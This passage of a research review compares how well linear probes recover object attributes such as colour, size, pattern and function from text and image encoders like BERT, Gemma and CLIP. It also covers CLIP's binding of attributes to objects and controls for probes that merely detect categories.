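### A comparison with trained probes

Oneata and colleagues used the same kind of trained probe to test text and image encoders on 278 attributes. The static models received only the object's name. BERT, DeBERTa and Gemma received the name in sentences, and the image encoders received photographs. The table also includes errors on Binder's ratings, where lower is better.

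| Encoder | Learned from | F1 points above chance | Error on Binder's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 33.8 | not reported |
| GloVe | Text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| FastText | Text | 40.2 | 0.91 |
| CLIP, text encoder | Text and images | 43.0 | 0.81 |
| Numberbatch | Text and a knowledge graph | 44.1 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma | Text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
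| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| CLIP, image encoder | Text and images | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP, image encoder | Text and images | 50.1 | 0.71 |

Averaged over all attributes, CLIP's text encoder scores 9 points higher than BERT, which agrees with the results on typical colours. But it scores lower than DeBERTa and Gemma, which were trained only on text, so a text encoder can do well overall without training on images. The averages don't show whether this is also true for colour, because CLIP's text encoder could be ahead of DeBERTa and Gemma on colours and behind on the other attributes.

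Numberbatch scored 5 points higher than GloVe with vectors of the same length, which is consistent with reporting bias. Its vectors combine GloVe and word2vec with ConceptNet, a graph of 21 million links between words and phrases, many of which record everyday facts that people seldom write down elsewhere. Da and Kasai also used ConceptNet, which raised BERT's median F1 from 82.7 to 90.7. However, their method checked whether the graph linked the object to the attribute, so the graph sometimes supplied the answer directly.

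The static models were at a disadvantage because they use the same embedding for "bat" the animal and "bat" the piece of sports equipment, while the labels and photographs refer to only one of the two. Some of the gap between GloVe and the other encoders may therefore come from ambiguous words rather than from limits on what can be learned from text.

At the top, the difference between SigLIP and Gemma is only 0.3 points, which is too small to rank them.

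### Results by type of attribute

Oneata and colleagues sort the attributes into ten types. Categories, visible motion and taste were the easiest to predict, though the result for taste is based on only two attributes, "tastes good" and "tastes sweet". Colour was not among the easiest types. Image encoders generally predicted it better than the static word vectors did and, to some extent, better than Gemma and DeBERTa. The type for form and surface includes attributes as different as "has 4 legs" and "made of wood", on which Gemma's scores differed by 26 points. Stripes and spots would belong to this type, so its average score would be a poor guide to how well they can be predicted.

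The easiest attribute for nearly every model was "is mammal", and the hardest was always "different sizes", which applies to things that come in several sizes. Unlike most attributes, "different sizes" describes how members of a kind, such as balls, differ from each other. A photograph can't show this, and averaging the embeddings of several photographs removes much of the variation that might reveal it. Text models did no better, though, and the labels may be part of the reason, since almost any manufactured object could count as a positive.

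The models' scores are correlated across attributes, so an attribute that is hard to recover from GloVe tends to be hard to recover from SigLIP too. Scores are most similar among models trained on the same kind of input, and CLIP's text encoder is closer to the image encoders than the other text models are. The overall correlation suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the attribute and its labels, such as the number of positive examples, rather than from the shortcomings of a particular encoder.

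### Why images help with function

Image encoders matched or beat the text models on functional and encyclopaedic attributes, although text models might be expected to do better on what things are used for. Even DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels or captions, scored higher overall than GloVe and FastText.

The probe learns an object's function from the labelled concepts, so the encoder doesn't have to supply it. If an encoder places pictures of an unfamiliar saw close to pictures of other tools, the probe can carry over the label "used for carpentry" from the tools in its training set. Much of the success in predicting functions may therefore depend on recognising the kind of object. Backgrounds also provide clues, but these can mislead. The probes on Swin-V2 and on CLIP's image encoder predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because tablecloths usually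 appear on tables.

The pattern also has exceptions, and averaging over a whole attribute type hides differences between individual attributes. Gemma scored 51.0 on "is dangerous", against 44.8 for CLIP's image encoder and 38.7 for Swin-V2. On "tastes sweet", both image encoders scored 72.9 and Gemma scored 71.8. Dangerous things include animals, weapons, chemicals and vehicles, which look nothing alike, whereas sweet things are nearly all food.

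CLIP gives a cleaner comparison of names with pictures because its text and image encoders were trained together on the same data. The image encoder scored higher on all four attributes for which Oneata and colleagues publish separate scores, by 4 to 6 points on legs, wood and danger and by 13 on "tastes sweet". Pictures of an object evidently support better predictions than its name does, even in a model trained to match the two.

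### Colours and sizes from a single noun

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) provide the most direct test of bare names in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*. They gave single-noun prompts, such as "bear", to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that reads prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and probed both CLIP and the later stages that produce the image. Their labels came from a set of 1,000 nouns and 229 questions, such as "Is it yellow?", "Is it round?" and "Is it bigger than a car?" At least three people answered each question about each noun on a scale from 1 to 5.

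Each probe was a linear regression with an L2 penalty. Braunstein and colleagues first compressed the embeddings to about 120 dimensions, then trained on 800 nouns and tested on the other 200, repeating this five times with a different 200 held out each time. To test whether a probe beat chance, they shuffled the human ratings of the test nouns 2,500 times and counted how often the predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones.

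On CLIP's output, only four of the 229 questions failed this test in any rotation: whether an object is a person, has a specific gender, has feathers, or is dense. For the first three, almost all nouns have the same rating, so the probe had few examples to learn from. Density, by contrast, depends on the ratio of weight to size, and captions rarely mention it. All the questions about particular colours passed, including red, yellow, green, blue, brown and black.

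However, a probe can pass the test with weak predictions. With 200 test nouns, it needs a correlation of only about 0.12 between predicted and real ratings, which explains little more than 1% of the variation. A useless probe would almost never pass in all five rotations, so the names clearly carry some information about colour, but the test doesn't show how much.

Braunstein and colleagues report the typical error in rating points. Questions about colour, shape, size and material had a larger average error than the remaining questions, such as "Do you love it?" The seven size questions were an exception, with errors below average in CLIP's later layers. These comparisons can mislead because if nearly all nouns have the same rating on a question, a probe that always predicts the average also has a small error. A fairer measure would divide the error by how much the ratings vary, as R² does.

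The error was lowest after CLIP's last layer and higher at every image-generation step. The language models that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested did best before the last layer. The difference might arise because CLIP's last layer is trained to match captions with pictures rather than to predict words.

### Colour, pattern and size as matters of degree

Text models did relatively better on Binder's ratings, which include colour, pattern and size. Gemma and DeBERTa had the lowest errors of all the encoders, even though DeBERTa was well behind SigLIP on the yes-or-no attributes.

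Part of the ranking may be an artefact of the regression. A regression trained on few words, with no penalty on the weights, tends to be least stable when the embedding has about as many dimensions as there are training words, and more stable when it has many more. GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch have 300 dimensions, fewer than the other models, and some of the largest errors.

Error was lowest on the "angry" scale and, for most models, highest on "sound". Few everyday objects make anyone angry, so a probe that always predicts a low rating would do well on that scale. Because errors are measured in rating points, scales on which objects differ widely, such as size, leave more room for error.

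SCRIBE, the system by Kolling and colleagues, estimates the same ratings by asking language models in words, so it tests a whole model's answers rather than what a linear probe can read from an embedding. Its correlation of 0.77 with Binder's ratings is the average over words of the correlation across each word's 65 ratings. A model can therefore score well by rating a lemon higher for taste than for speech, even if its ratings are a poor guide to which objects are large. Kolling and colleagues give no separate accuracy for colour, pattern or size.

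Such ratings depend on whether the prompt defines the property. When the prompt gave only the property's name, such as "Pattern", instead of its definition, "has a characteristic visual texture or surface pattern", the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.60. Rewording the question while keeping the definition made little difference.

People also disagree somewhat when they rate the same thing. Binder's original ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with new ratings that Kolling and colleagues collected for words without context, and the models' average had a correlation of 0.73. For this kind of label, the models therefore predict one group's ratings nearly as well as another group's ratings do. Perfect agreement is unlikely because a word by itself can leave an attribute such as size open. "Egg" could mean the enormous ostrich egg in one of the study's sentences or the tiny, barely visible egg in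 another.

### Names that the encoder does not know

A probe can recover an implied attribute only if the encoder has learned something about the name. Gare and colleagues report an extreme case, in which CLIP matched only 3% of the photographs in the iNaturalist collection to the right scientific name. When they replaced each name with visual words chosen from a few photographs of the class, accuracy rose to 7.25%.

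They conclude that the text encoder has no grounding for names such as *Cristidiscoidea*. The improvement was small, which suggests that this was not the only problem. Many species look alike, and most of the roughly 600 visual words available were better suited to describing people. The test matched photographs with names and did not probe attributes, so it doesn't measure how well a probe would find, say, the colour of a species from its scientific name. But if the encoder can't connect a name to pictures of its species, the name's embedding is unlikely to hold much about how the species looks.

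Common names create the opposite problem, because many of them describe the object. "Red-winged blackbird" contains the names of two colours, and a probe that predicts black from it may only be detecting part of the word. The scientific name, *Agelaius phoeniceus*, contains no colour word that an encoder trained only on English would recognise. Researchers who use CUB's species names as input could run the probe on both common and scientific names. If accuracy were much lower for the scientific names, the probe may have relied on the wording of the common names, or the encoder may not have known the scientific ones. Repeating the comparison without the species whose common names mention a colour would help distinguish these explanations.

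### Larger and newer models

All the text encoders probed here are small by the standards of late 2026, and most are several years old. The Gemma model used by Oneata and colleagues has two billion parameters, and CLIP's text encoder has 151 million. Larger models may well do better. In SCRIBE, the model with 70 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.74 with Binder's ratings, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the three models with seven or eight billion. Any current chatbot can answer that lemons are yellow, but it is still an open question whether a linear probe can read this information from a large model's embedding of the name, and at which layer.

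Recent work on newer models has mostly used inputs other than object names. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) studies Qwen3-8B, LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-7B with prompts that give a colour as a code, such as the hexadecimal codes used on web pages. These prompts can show how a model arranges colours relative to one another, but not whether it connects yellow with lemons.

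*A failure of Imagination* (2026) addresses more directly whether training with images changes text embeddings. It uses linear probes on embeddings of code that draws shapes to predict how many rectangles or trapeziums the code will draw. The probes beat chance, and did poorly on a network with random weights, but they scored about the same on vision-language models as on text-only ones. The two groups also differed little in how well their embeddings of the code could be aligned with DINOv2's embeddings of the finished drawings.

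This seems to conflict with the large advantage that Alper and colleagues found for CLIP, but the tasks are very different and the models were trained differently. Counting shapes in code requires working out what a program does, while an encoder can learn the typical colour of a banana from captioned photographs. CLIP's text encoder was trained from the start to match images, whereas a vision-language model usually starts as a language model trained on text, with images added later. Running both groups of models on the same object names, with the same trained probes, would show which of these differences matters.

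## Which attributes can be recovered from a caption, and for which object

When a caption describes two objects, a probe may recover an attribute because the word for it is in the input, without showing which object has that attribute. For example, "blue cylinder and red cube" and "red cylinder and blue cube" contain the same words, so a probe for "blue" can succeed on both even if the embedding has lost which object is blue. Researchers call the link between an attribute and its object "binding", and they call a model that keeps the words but loses these links a "bag of words".

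Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding with two lists. The feature code F records which features a scene contains, such as blue, red, cube and cylinder. The object code O records which objects it contains, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. The binding information that an embedding Z holds beyond the features is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F),

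where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the objects for someone who knows the features, and the second is what remains of it for someone who also knows the embedding. For the cylinder and the cube, the features leave two equally likely arrangements, so the first term is 1 bit. An embedding that distinguishes the two captions holds that bit, and a bag of words holds none of it.

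A probe on a bag of words can still narrow the cube's colour down to the two colours in the caption and guess between them. With eight possible colours, it would still be right half the time, so accuracy above one in eight is not evidence of binding.

### Probing for the colour of a chosen object

Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP on three sets of computer-generated pictures with captions in a fixed form, such as "blue cylinder and red cube". CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has 32 animals and shows them in pairs, with one animal blue and the other red, or one with a grass surface and the other with a stone surface. The animal on the left is always the blue or grass one, so a probe could infer the attribute from the position. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore made PUG:SPARE, in which 12 animals appear in eight colours that do not depend on position.

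For each object, one linear probe predicts its attribute from the embedding of the whole caption, and another predicts it from the embedding of the picture. A separate matching test measures how often CLIP gives a picture a higher similarity to its true caption than to one with the attributes swapped, where guessing is right half the time. The last column gives the result of the matching test after a correction described below.

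| Data | Chance for probes | Text probe | Image probe | CLIP's matching | Matching after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The probes nearly always found the right colour for the right object, while CLIP's own matching of pictures to captions was close to chance. The picture and caption embeddings each contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it compares them.

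In CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects, the text probes' accuracy stayed above 0.8, while the image probes' accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. A scene with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe found the colours of all three. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that text is easier because each object has its own words, whereas objects in a picture can overlap.

A search task gave further evidence for images. Half the pictures contained only green spheres and red cubes. The other half also contained one red sphere, which shared its colour with the cubes and its shape with the green spheres. A linear probe detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Matching the pictures to captions with and without "a red sphere" did no better than chance.

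### The bag-of-words control

An embedding with hundreds of numbers might let a probe find the cube's colour even if the encoder did not bind colours to objects. To check this, Koishigarina and colleagues gave CLIP's encoders new random weights and trained them only to report which colours were present. On CLEVR, probes on these encoders scored 0.85 for text and 0.66 for images, compared with 1.00 and 0.96 for the original encoders.

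The control shows that probes don't succeed equally well on every long embedding, but an accuracy of 0.85 is too high for a real bag of words. Two objects in a CLEVR scene have the same colour about one time in eight, and a bag of words is then enough to identify it. In the other scenes the probe has to guess between two colours, so its expected accuracy is 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 ≈ 0.56. The image control is not far above this, but the text control must have kept much of the binding, since its training neither rewarded nor penalised linking colours to objects.

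A later study by the same team, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), supports this. It rebuilt caption embeddings from the average embedding of each object, then used a probe to choose among 400 objects. The probe was right 99% of the time for CLIP and 82% for an untrained encoder with random weights. Word order already determines which colour belongs to which object, and even an untrained encoder preserves much of that information. The near-perfect text scores therefore show that CLIP's embedding contains the binding, but they are weak evidence that CLIP learned it in training.

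### Where CLIP fails

Uselis and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can find the binding. They found that the embedding of a caption with two objects is roughly a sum of one vector per object:

f("blue cylinder and red cube") ≈ u(blue cylinder) + u(red cube).

Such sums accounted for 90–92% of the variance in the text embeddings and 75–84% in CLIP's image embeddings. Uselis and colleagues also edited caption embeddings by subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another. Probes then gave the answer for the new object 99% of the time.

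Part of each object vector must be specific to its combination of colour and shape. If each vector were only a sum, so that u(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube), both captions would have the embedding u(blue) + u(red) + u(cylinder) + u(cube), and no probe could tell them apart. Uselis and colleagues found that a simple neural network could not learn CLIP's rule for combining a colour and a shape into an object vector. The rule seems to differ from one combination to the next, as if CLIP had memorised them. There is then little reason to expect the image and text encoders to learn the same rule. If their rules differ, cosine similarity mainly reflects what the two embeddings share, which is the list of colours and shapes.

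The probes' weights fit this explanation. On the three datasets, the weights of the image probes and the text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20, so the two encoders store an object's colour in very different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the text embedding by a matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding. They left CLIP unchanged and trained A to give true captions a higher similarity than swapped ones. This raised the matching accuracy to 94–97%, as the table shows, and the similarity between the probes' weights to 0.65–0.78. Since A can only rearrange what the text embedding already contains, CLIP's failure on these pictures comes from the comparison between image and text, not from either encoder.

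The linear map's correction does not generalise to coloured shapes missing from its training data. CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, and all of them appeared in training. The test held out only pairs, such as a brown cube next to a red cylinder. On a similar dataset that kept some coloured shapes, such as brown cubes, out of training, matching accuracy with the linear map was 1.3%. It was 94.3% when Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same data so that every coloured shape appeared in training. Uselis and colleagues trained models from scratch on enough different combinations that the models could bind unseen ones, so the limitation is not inherent in using a single vector.

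The gains were also smaller on ordinary photographs, where the linear map raised accuracy on a benchmark of swapped attributes from 63% to 69%. The same map lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images from 56% to 46%.

Huang and colleagues found that, in several pretrained vision encoders, the single vector that summarises a picture held less than half of the binding information. Most of what it held was in a quadratic form, so a probe would have to multiply the embedding's values by one another to read it. The vectors for the picture's patches together held nearly all of the binding information. These results need not contradict the high accuracies on CLEVR. Koishigarina and colleagues mainly probed for one colour in scenes with two objects, whereas Huang and colleagues' measure, in bits, covers every object and also depends on how certain the probe is.

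Text encoders also produce both word vectors and a summary vector, and the summary may be the better one to probe. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) warns that when a caption describes a red cube and a cylinder, CLIP's vector for the word "red" may be tied to the cylinder. *TIE* (2026) found that the final vectors of single words give no clear measure of which attribute belongs to which object, but that the attention between the attribute word and the object word in the encoder's first layer does.

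### How training captions decide which attributes survive

CLIP's training raises the similarity between each picture and its caption. If captions never mention size, the text embedding cannot reflect it, and an image embedding that varied with size would match the caption's embedding less closely. Training therefore pushes the image encoder to discard size. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove a version of this for an idealised training loss. Under their assumptions, the best possible embeddings depend only on attributes that the captions state correctly.

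The idea was tested by training new image and text encoders on 460,800 photographs with captions generated from templates. The photographs showed real objects in four colours, four shapes and two sizes, and were taken from three heights against three backgrounds. In one series of experiments, the captions mentioned only colour at first, then colour and shape, and so on. In the other, the captions mentioned every attribute, but for some attributes a random value replaced the true one 90% of the time. The random value was sometimes right by chance, so captions with a randomised shape still named the correct shape about a third of the time.

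Probes recovered the attributes that captions reliably stated and did poorly on those that captions left out or randomised. They also did poorly on randomised attributes in the text encoder's embeddings, which is more surprising because the caption still contains a word for the shape. That word was a poor guide to the picture during training, so the encoder kept little information about it. A caption's embedding can therefore lack an attribute that the caption states.

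When captions mentioned only colour, embeddings of two, three or four numbers all predicted colour nearly perfectly and everything else poorly, so making the embedding longer did not recover the omitted attributes.

An attribute that captions omit or distort can still be partly recovered if it is correlated with one they give correctly, much as the name of a fruit helps to predict its implied colour. In a simulation with ten numerical variables, the captions gave six correctly, distorted two and left out two. Linear probes on the image embeddings had an R² of at least 0.95 for the six and about 0 for the other four. When the variables were correlated, R² for those four rose to 0.57–0.67.

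These encoders were far more constrained than CLIP. In the main experiments on photographs, their embeddings had three to five numbers, while CLIP's have 512 or more. Real captions also mention most attributes at least occasionally, and even image encoders with random weights retain traces of colour and size. So attributes that captions rarely mention are probably weaker in CLIP's embeddings, but still present.

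Cai and colleagues also counted how often concepts appear in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. On average, a colour appeared in 2.16% of captions and an object in 1.63%, but terms for photo edits appeared in only about 0.01%. Models trained on this set recognised animals and objects better than emotions or character traits, which captions rarely mention. Cai and colleagues point out that emotions may also be harder to see, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

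### Colour, pattern and position compared

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, compared attributes by looking at which parts of a picture raise its similarity to a word. Their method uses the gradients of the similarity score to draw a heat map over the picture. For 50 CLEVR scenes, they compared the heat map for a word such as "red" with the outlines of the objects it describes. A higher cosine similarity means that the matching relied more on the right objects:

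| Attribute | Similarity of heat map to the right objects |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.58 |
| Size | 0.46 |
| Location | 0.28 |

Colour ranked first on four of their five measures and a close second on the fifth. Size and location were always the bottom two, in the same order on all but one measure. The heat map for "small cube" was much like that for "cube", and adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the map. The map for a phrase was usually very close to the sum of the maps for its words, as one would expect if CLIP's matching works like a bag of words.

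Heat maps describe how the two embeddings match, so they can't show what a probe would recover from either one alone. A low score for size could mean that both embeddings encode size but in different directions, as with the colours of particular objects. Zhao and colleagues also caution that no heat map is completely faithful to the model.

Although the average for colour is good, results differ greatly between colours. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures of a single shape on a plain background, comparing each picture with sentences such as "The color of the object is red". When the shape and background had different chromatic colours, such as red and green, CLIP matched the picture to the shape's colour 83% of the time, and to the background's colour 81% of the time when the sentences were about the background. So CLIP's matching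 can link a colour to the right part of a very simple picture. But when the shape was white, grey or black on a coloured background, CLIP matched the picture to the shape's colour in only 0.15% of cases.

Patterns are harder to compare, because CLEVR has none and the grass and stone surfaces in PUG:SPAR are tied to position. The best evidence comes from clothes. Forouzandehmehr, Korpeoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval*, used 50,000 items from the catalogue of the retailer H&M, each with a product description and usually a photograph. They embedded both with a version of CLIP adapted to fashion, then trained a small network to turn them into four separate vectors, one per attribute. For each attribute, the network learned how much weight to give to the text and how much to the image. Linear probes on the four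 vectors gave the ROC areas in the last two columns, where 0.5 is chance:

| Attribute | Weight on text | Weight on image | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pattern | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Target group (such as women or children) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Category | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Colour relies most on the image and category on the text, with pattern in between. The weights are weak evidence for this, because they are all close to a half and fixing them at a half only lowered search quality from 0.757 to 0.752. But they do depend on how useful the images are. When Forouzandehmehr and colleagues paired each description with a photograph of another product, the weights for all four attributes shifted towards text.

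Adding images raised the probe score for colour by 0.27 but the score for category by only 0.01. Some of the gain may come from the encoder, because the text-only version used ordinary CLIP instead of the fashion model. The score for colour from text was low here but perfect on CLEVR, where captions name every colour with one of eight words. A product description may call the same dark blue "navy", "midnight" or "ink". How well a probe recovers colour from a caption depends as much on how people write captions as on the encoder.

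### Why size is harder than colour

A red patch looks red next to almost anything, but whether an object is small depends on what it is compared with. A small elephant is bigger than a large mouse, and either can fill the frame of a photograph. Because the word "small" goes with no consistent visual feature, training on captioned pictures does less to make the encoders preserve it. The randomised captions similarly contained a word that was a poor guide to the picture.

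The size labels are also ambiguous, since "a small elephant" could be labelled small because the caption says so, or large because elephants are. Probes on object names also had trouble with size, and "different sizes" was always the hardest attribute.

A linear probe can in principle make a comparison, because a difference is a weighted sum. If one direction in the embedding recorded an animal's actual size s and another recorded the typical size t of its kind, the probe could test whether s − t is above zero. Comparing two objects also requires binding, meaning that the embedding must preserve which size belongs to which object. Without binding, the probe cannot subtract the sphere's size from the cube's to decide whether the cube is larger. A probe for the cube's colour needs only one colour to be linked to one object.

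Size was hard for a linear probe to predict even in the photographs used by Cai and colleagues, which had just two sizes. When the captions stated size correctly, the probe predicted it less accurately than a small neural network did, though colour and shape were generally easier for the probe. One possible reason is that enlarging a cup and enlarging a croissant change the embedding in different directions, so no single set of weights suits both. Another is that an embedding of only three numbers had to separate 32 combinations of colour, shape and size. Training a separate size probe for each shape, and repeating the test with longer embeddings, would help distinguish these explanations.

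## Whether the probe has found the attribute or the kind of object

Nearly everything that tastes sweet is food. A probe for "tastes sweet" can therefore do well by detecting food, and testing it on held-out concepts won't reveal this, because the held-out sweet things are also food. Oneata and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. A probe may pick up any property that its positive examples share, and the encoder may represent their category much more clearly than the attribute. The same doubt applies to attributes such as "eats grass", whose positive examples are all animals.

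A probe can score well on an attribute by detecting only a category. Suppose, using invented counts, that 300 of the 1,854 THINGS concepts are food and that 100 of these, and no other concepts, taste sweet. A probe that accepts all food and nothing else finds every sweet thing with a precision of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.50. The chance score is only 0.05, so the probe has a selectivity of 45 points without any information about sweetness. If 200 of the foods were sweet, its F1 would be 0.80.

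Some of the probes' mistakes also suggest that they detect the kind of object rather than the attribute. In the sample of predictions that Oneata and colleagues published, the probes on Gemma, Swin-V2 and both CLIP encoders wrongly predicted that a kangaroo has four legs, as a probe that detected mammals would.

### Attributes that stay inside one category

To see how general the problem is, Oneata and colleagues calculated what share of each attribute's positive examples belonged to a single supercategory, such as food, and correlated this share with the attribute's F1 selectivity. The correlation was 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.55 for its text encoder, so the share accounts for about a third of the variation in selectivity between attributes for these two encoders. For the other trained encoders, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.58, with Gemma at 0.54.

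The correlation fits the objection but doesn't prove it. SigLIP with random weights still has a correlation of 0.34, although it has never learned to recognise food. Members of one category tend to look alike and occur in similar texts, so an attribute confined to one category may be easier to learn for several reasons.

The share is also an incomplete measure of what category detection could achieve, because it is only the recall of a probe that accepts the whole category. Precision depends on how many members of the category lack the attribute, so a high share does not imply high precision, although Oneata and colleagues take it to. All grass-eaters are animals, so the share for "eats grass" is close to 1, yet an animal detector would be wrong about every cat and eagle. A more direct test would compare the probe's F1 for each attribute with the best F1 that category labels alone can reach.

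### Attributes that cut across categories

A probe that could only detect one category would do badly on "is dangerous", which applies to tigers, guns, drugs and diseases. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tested such attributes on word2vec embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They compared trained classifiers with a method that uses only overall similarity, averaging the vectors of example words that have the attribute and accepting the words nearest to that average. They take success by the classifier alone as a sign that the embedding encodes the attribute, because if both methods succeed, the attribute may simply follow from general similarity.

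The choice of negative examples matters here. Sommerauer and Fokkens derived some by logic, for example that food has no wheels, but a classifier trained on those might only learn to separate vehicles from food. They therefore also asked crowd workers about words similar to the positive ones, such as the neighbours of "car", "sledge" and "ship" for "has wheels". The table gives F1 scores, and the numbers of positive and negative words determine the score for accepting every word:

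| Attribute | Positive words | Negative words | Accept all | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 142 | 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Dangerous | 177 | 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Dangerous (crowd labels only) | 131 | 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Has wheels | 79 | 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Made of wood | 87 | 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Black | 42 | 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
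| Red | 29 | 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Yellow | 24 | 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

For "is dangerous", the classifier beat the nearest-neighbour method by 30 points. Its score fell by only 2 points on the crowd-labelled words, which had a better balance of categories, so easy negatives explain little of its success. But the 30-point gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because most words in the set were dangerous. Accepting every word would have given an F1 of 0.77, well above the nearest-neighbour method's 0.58. That method accepts at most 1,000 neighbours and misses dangerous words far from the average. A classifier that used only similarity to the average would be a fairer comparison, and Sommerauer and Fokkens list it as future work.

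The predictions for single words are more informative, though this evidence comes from only a handful of words. The classifiers accepted "rhinoceros" but rejected "giraffe" and "zebra", so they did not treat all large animals alike. They also accepted "Hepatitis C", although the only other disease-like word in the set was "allergy". For "found in seas", where nearly all the positive examples were fish or other underwater animals, they accepted "gannet", a seabird. A linear probe could accept several kinds of thing by adding separate weights for weapons, drugs and predators, but this would not easily explain "Hepatitis C".

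The results for colours are weaker. Yellow and red scored only 6 and 9 points more than a baseline that accepts every word. Black and "made of wood" scored much better, but Sommerauer and Fokkens explain this by the categories of the objects. Many of the black things in their data were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food. "Made of wood" also has one of the largest gaps in score between the two methods, so by their criterion it should count as encoded. A large gap is therefore not enough to rule out category detection.

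In a first test on a wider range of attributes, Sommerauer and Fokkens found that F1 rose with the average similarity between an attribute's positive words, even for the classifiers. The correlation was 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.72 for the nearest-neighbour method. Consistent with this, Oneata and colleagues later found that attributes confined to one category are easier to predict.

### Predicting features that make no sense

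Herasimchyk and colleagues doubt that prediction scores are evidence about individual attributes at all. They used one regression to predict all the McRae features together from BERT's embeddings, again scored by F1 on each concept's top ten. For Binder's ratings, they used the rank correlation between the predicted and real ratings. They then replaced the real features with altered or meaningless ones and repeated the test. The ceiling in the table is the score when the regression receives the target values themselves as input:

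| Target | Measure | Score from BERT | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae features | F1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| McRae, features shuffled | F1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| McRae, categories scrambled | F1 | 0.23 | not reported |
| Binder ratings | Correlation | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Binder, nonsense values | Correlation | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With ceilings as different as 0.27 and 0.90, the scores for the real McRae features and the real Binder ratings can't be compared.

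The second test replaced each concept's features with the same number of random ones. BERT's embeddings can't contain such assignments, yet F1 was 0.10. Since a concept has 13.4 features on average, this means that about 1.2 of the ten features predicted for each concept were correct. If all 2,526 features were equally common, guessing would get only about 0.05 of the ten right. The score was probably higher because some features were still much more common than others after the shuffling, so the regression could predict the common ones for every concept, regardless of its embedding.

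In the third test, Herasimchyk and colleagues changed only the category features. The raven, for example, might be labelled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.23, or from about 2.9 correct features in ten to 2.7. They found the small drop surprising because embeddings are known to reflect categories well. But the test scrambled only the labels. BERT's vector for "raven" still resembled those of other birds, so the regression could use that resemblance to predict wings and feathers. The test therefore shows that an overall score can hide the failure of a whole group of features, but not that the predictions were independent of categories.

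The nonsense values for Binder's scales were the differences in length between the word and the name of the scale. The five-letter word "lemon" gets 0 for "taste", 2 for "pattern" and 5 for "unpleasant", while "coffee" gets 1, 1 and 4. Scales with long names get high values for almost every word, so the regression can rank the scales fairly well by predicting the same values for every word. That is enough for a correlation of 0.71, close to the 0.74 for real ratings.

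A different measure did separate real ratings from nonsense values. For each concept, Herasimchyk and colleagues checked what share of its ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also nearest to the predicted vector. On Binder's data, the share was 0.56 for real ratings, 0.30 for the nonsense values and 0.19 for shuffled ratings. (Guessing would give about 0.19 if the neighbours came from a test set of 54 words, a tenth of the data.) They conclude that these mappings measure geometric similarity. Concepts that are close in the norms also tend to be close in BERT's embeddings, but this does not show which features make them similar. Two birds can be close in both spaces because they are both birds, even if the embedding does not separately encode that they have wings.

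### What carries over to one probe per attribute

The tests by Herasimchyk and colleagues differ from a test with a separate linear probe for each attribute, most importantly in their scoring. They rank the features of one concept, so a regression scores better if it ranks generally common features highly. A separate probe for "is yellow" has to rank concepts, and it scores no better than a simple baseline if it gives every concept the same answer. With shuffled labels, it would therefore stay close to chance.

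The nonsense values are a much weaker control than they seem, for the same reason. For the "taste" scale alone, the nonsense value is the difference between a word's length and five. If a probe predicted this for new words, it would have found information about word length, which is a real property of words. Braunstein and colleagues ran a fairer control for separate probes on CLIP's embeddings by shuffling the human ratings for each question. With the real ratings, the probes still beat chance on nearly all the questions.

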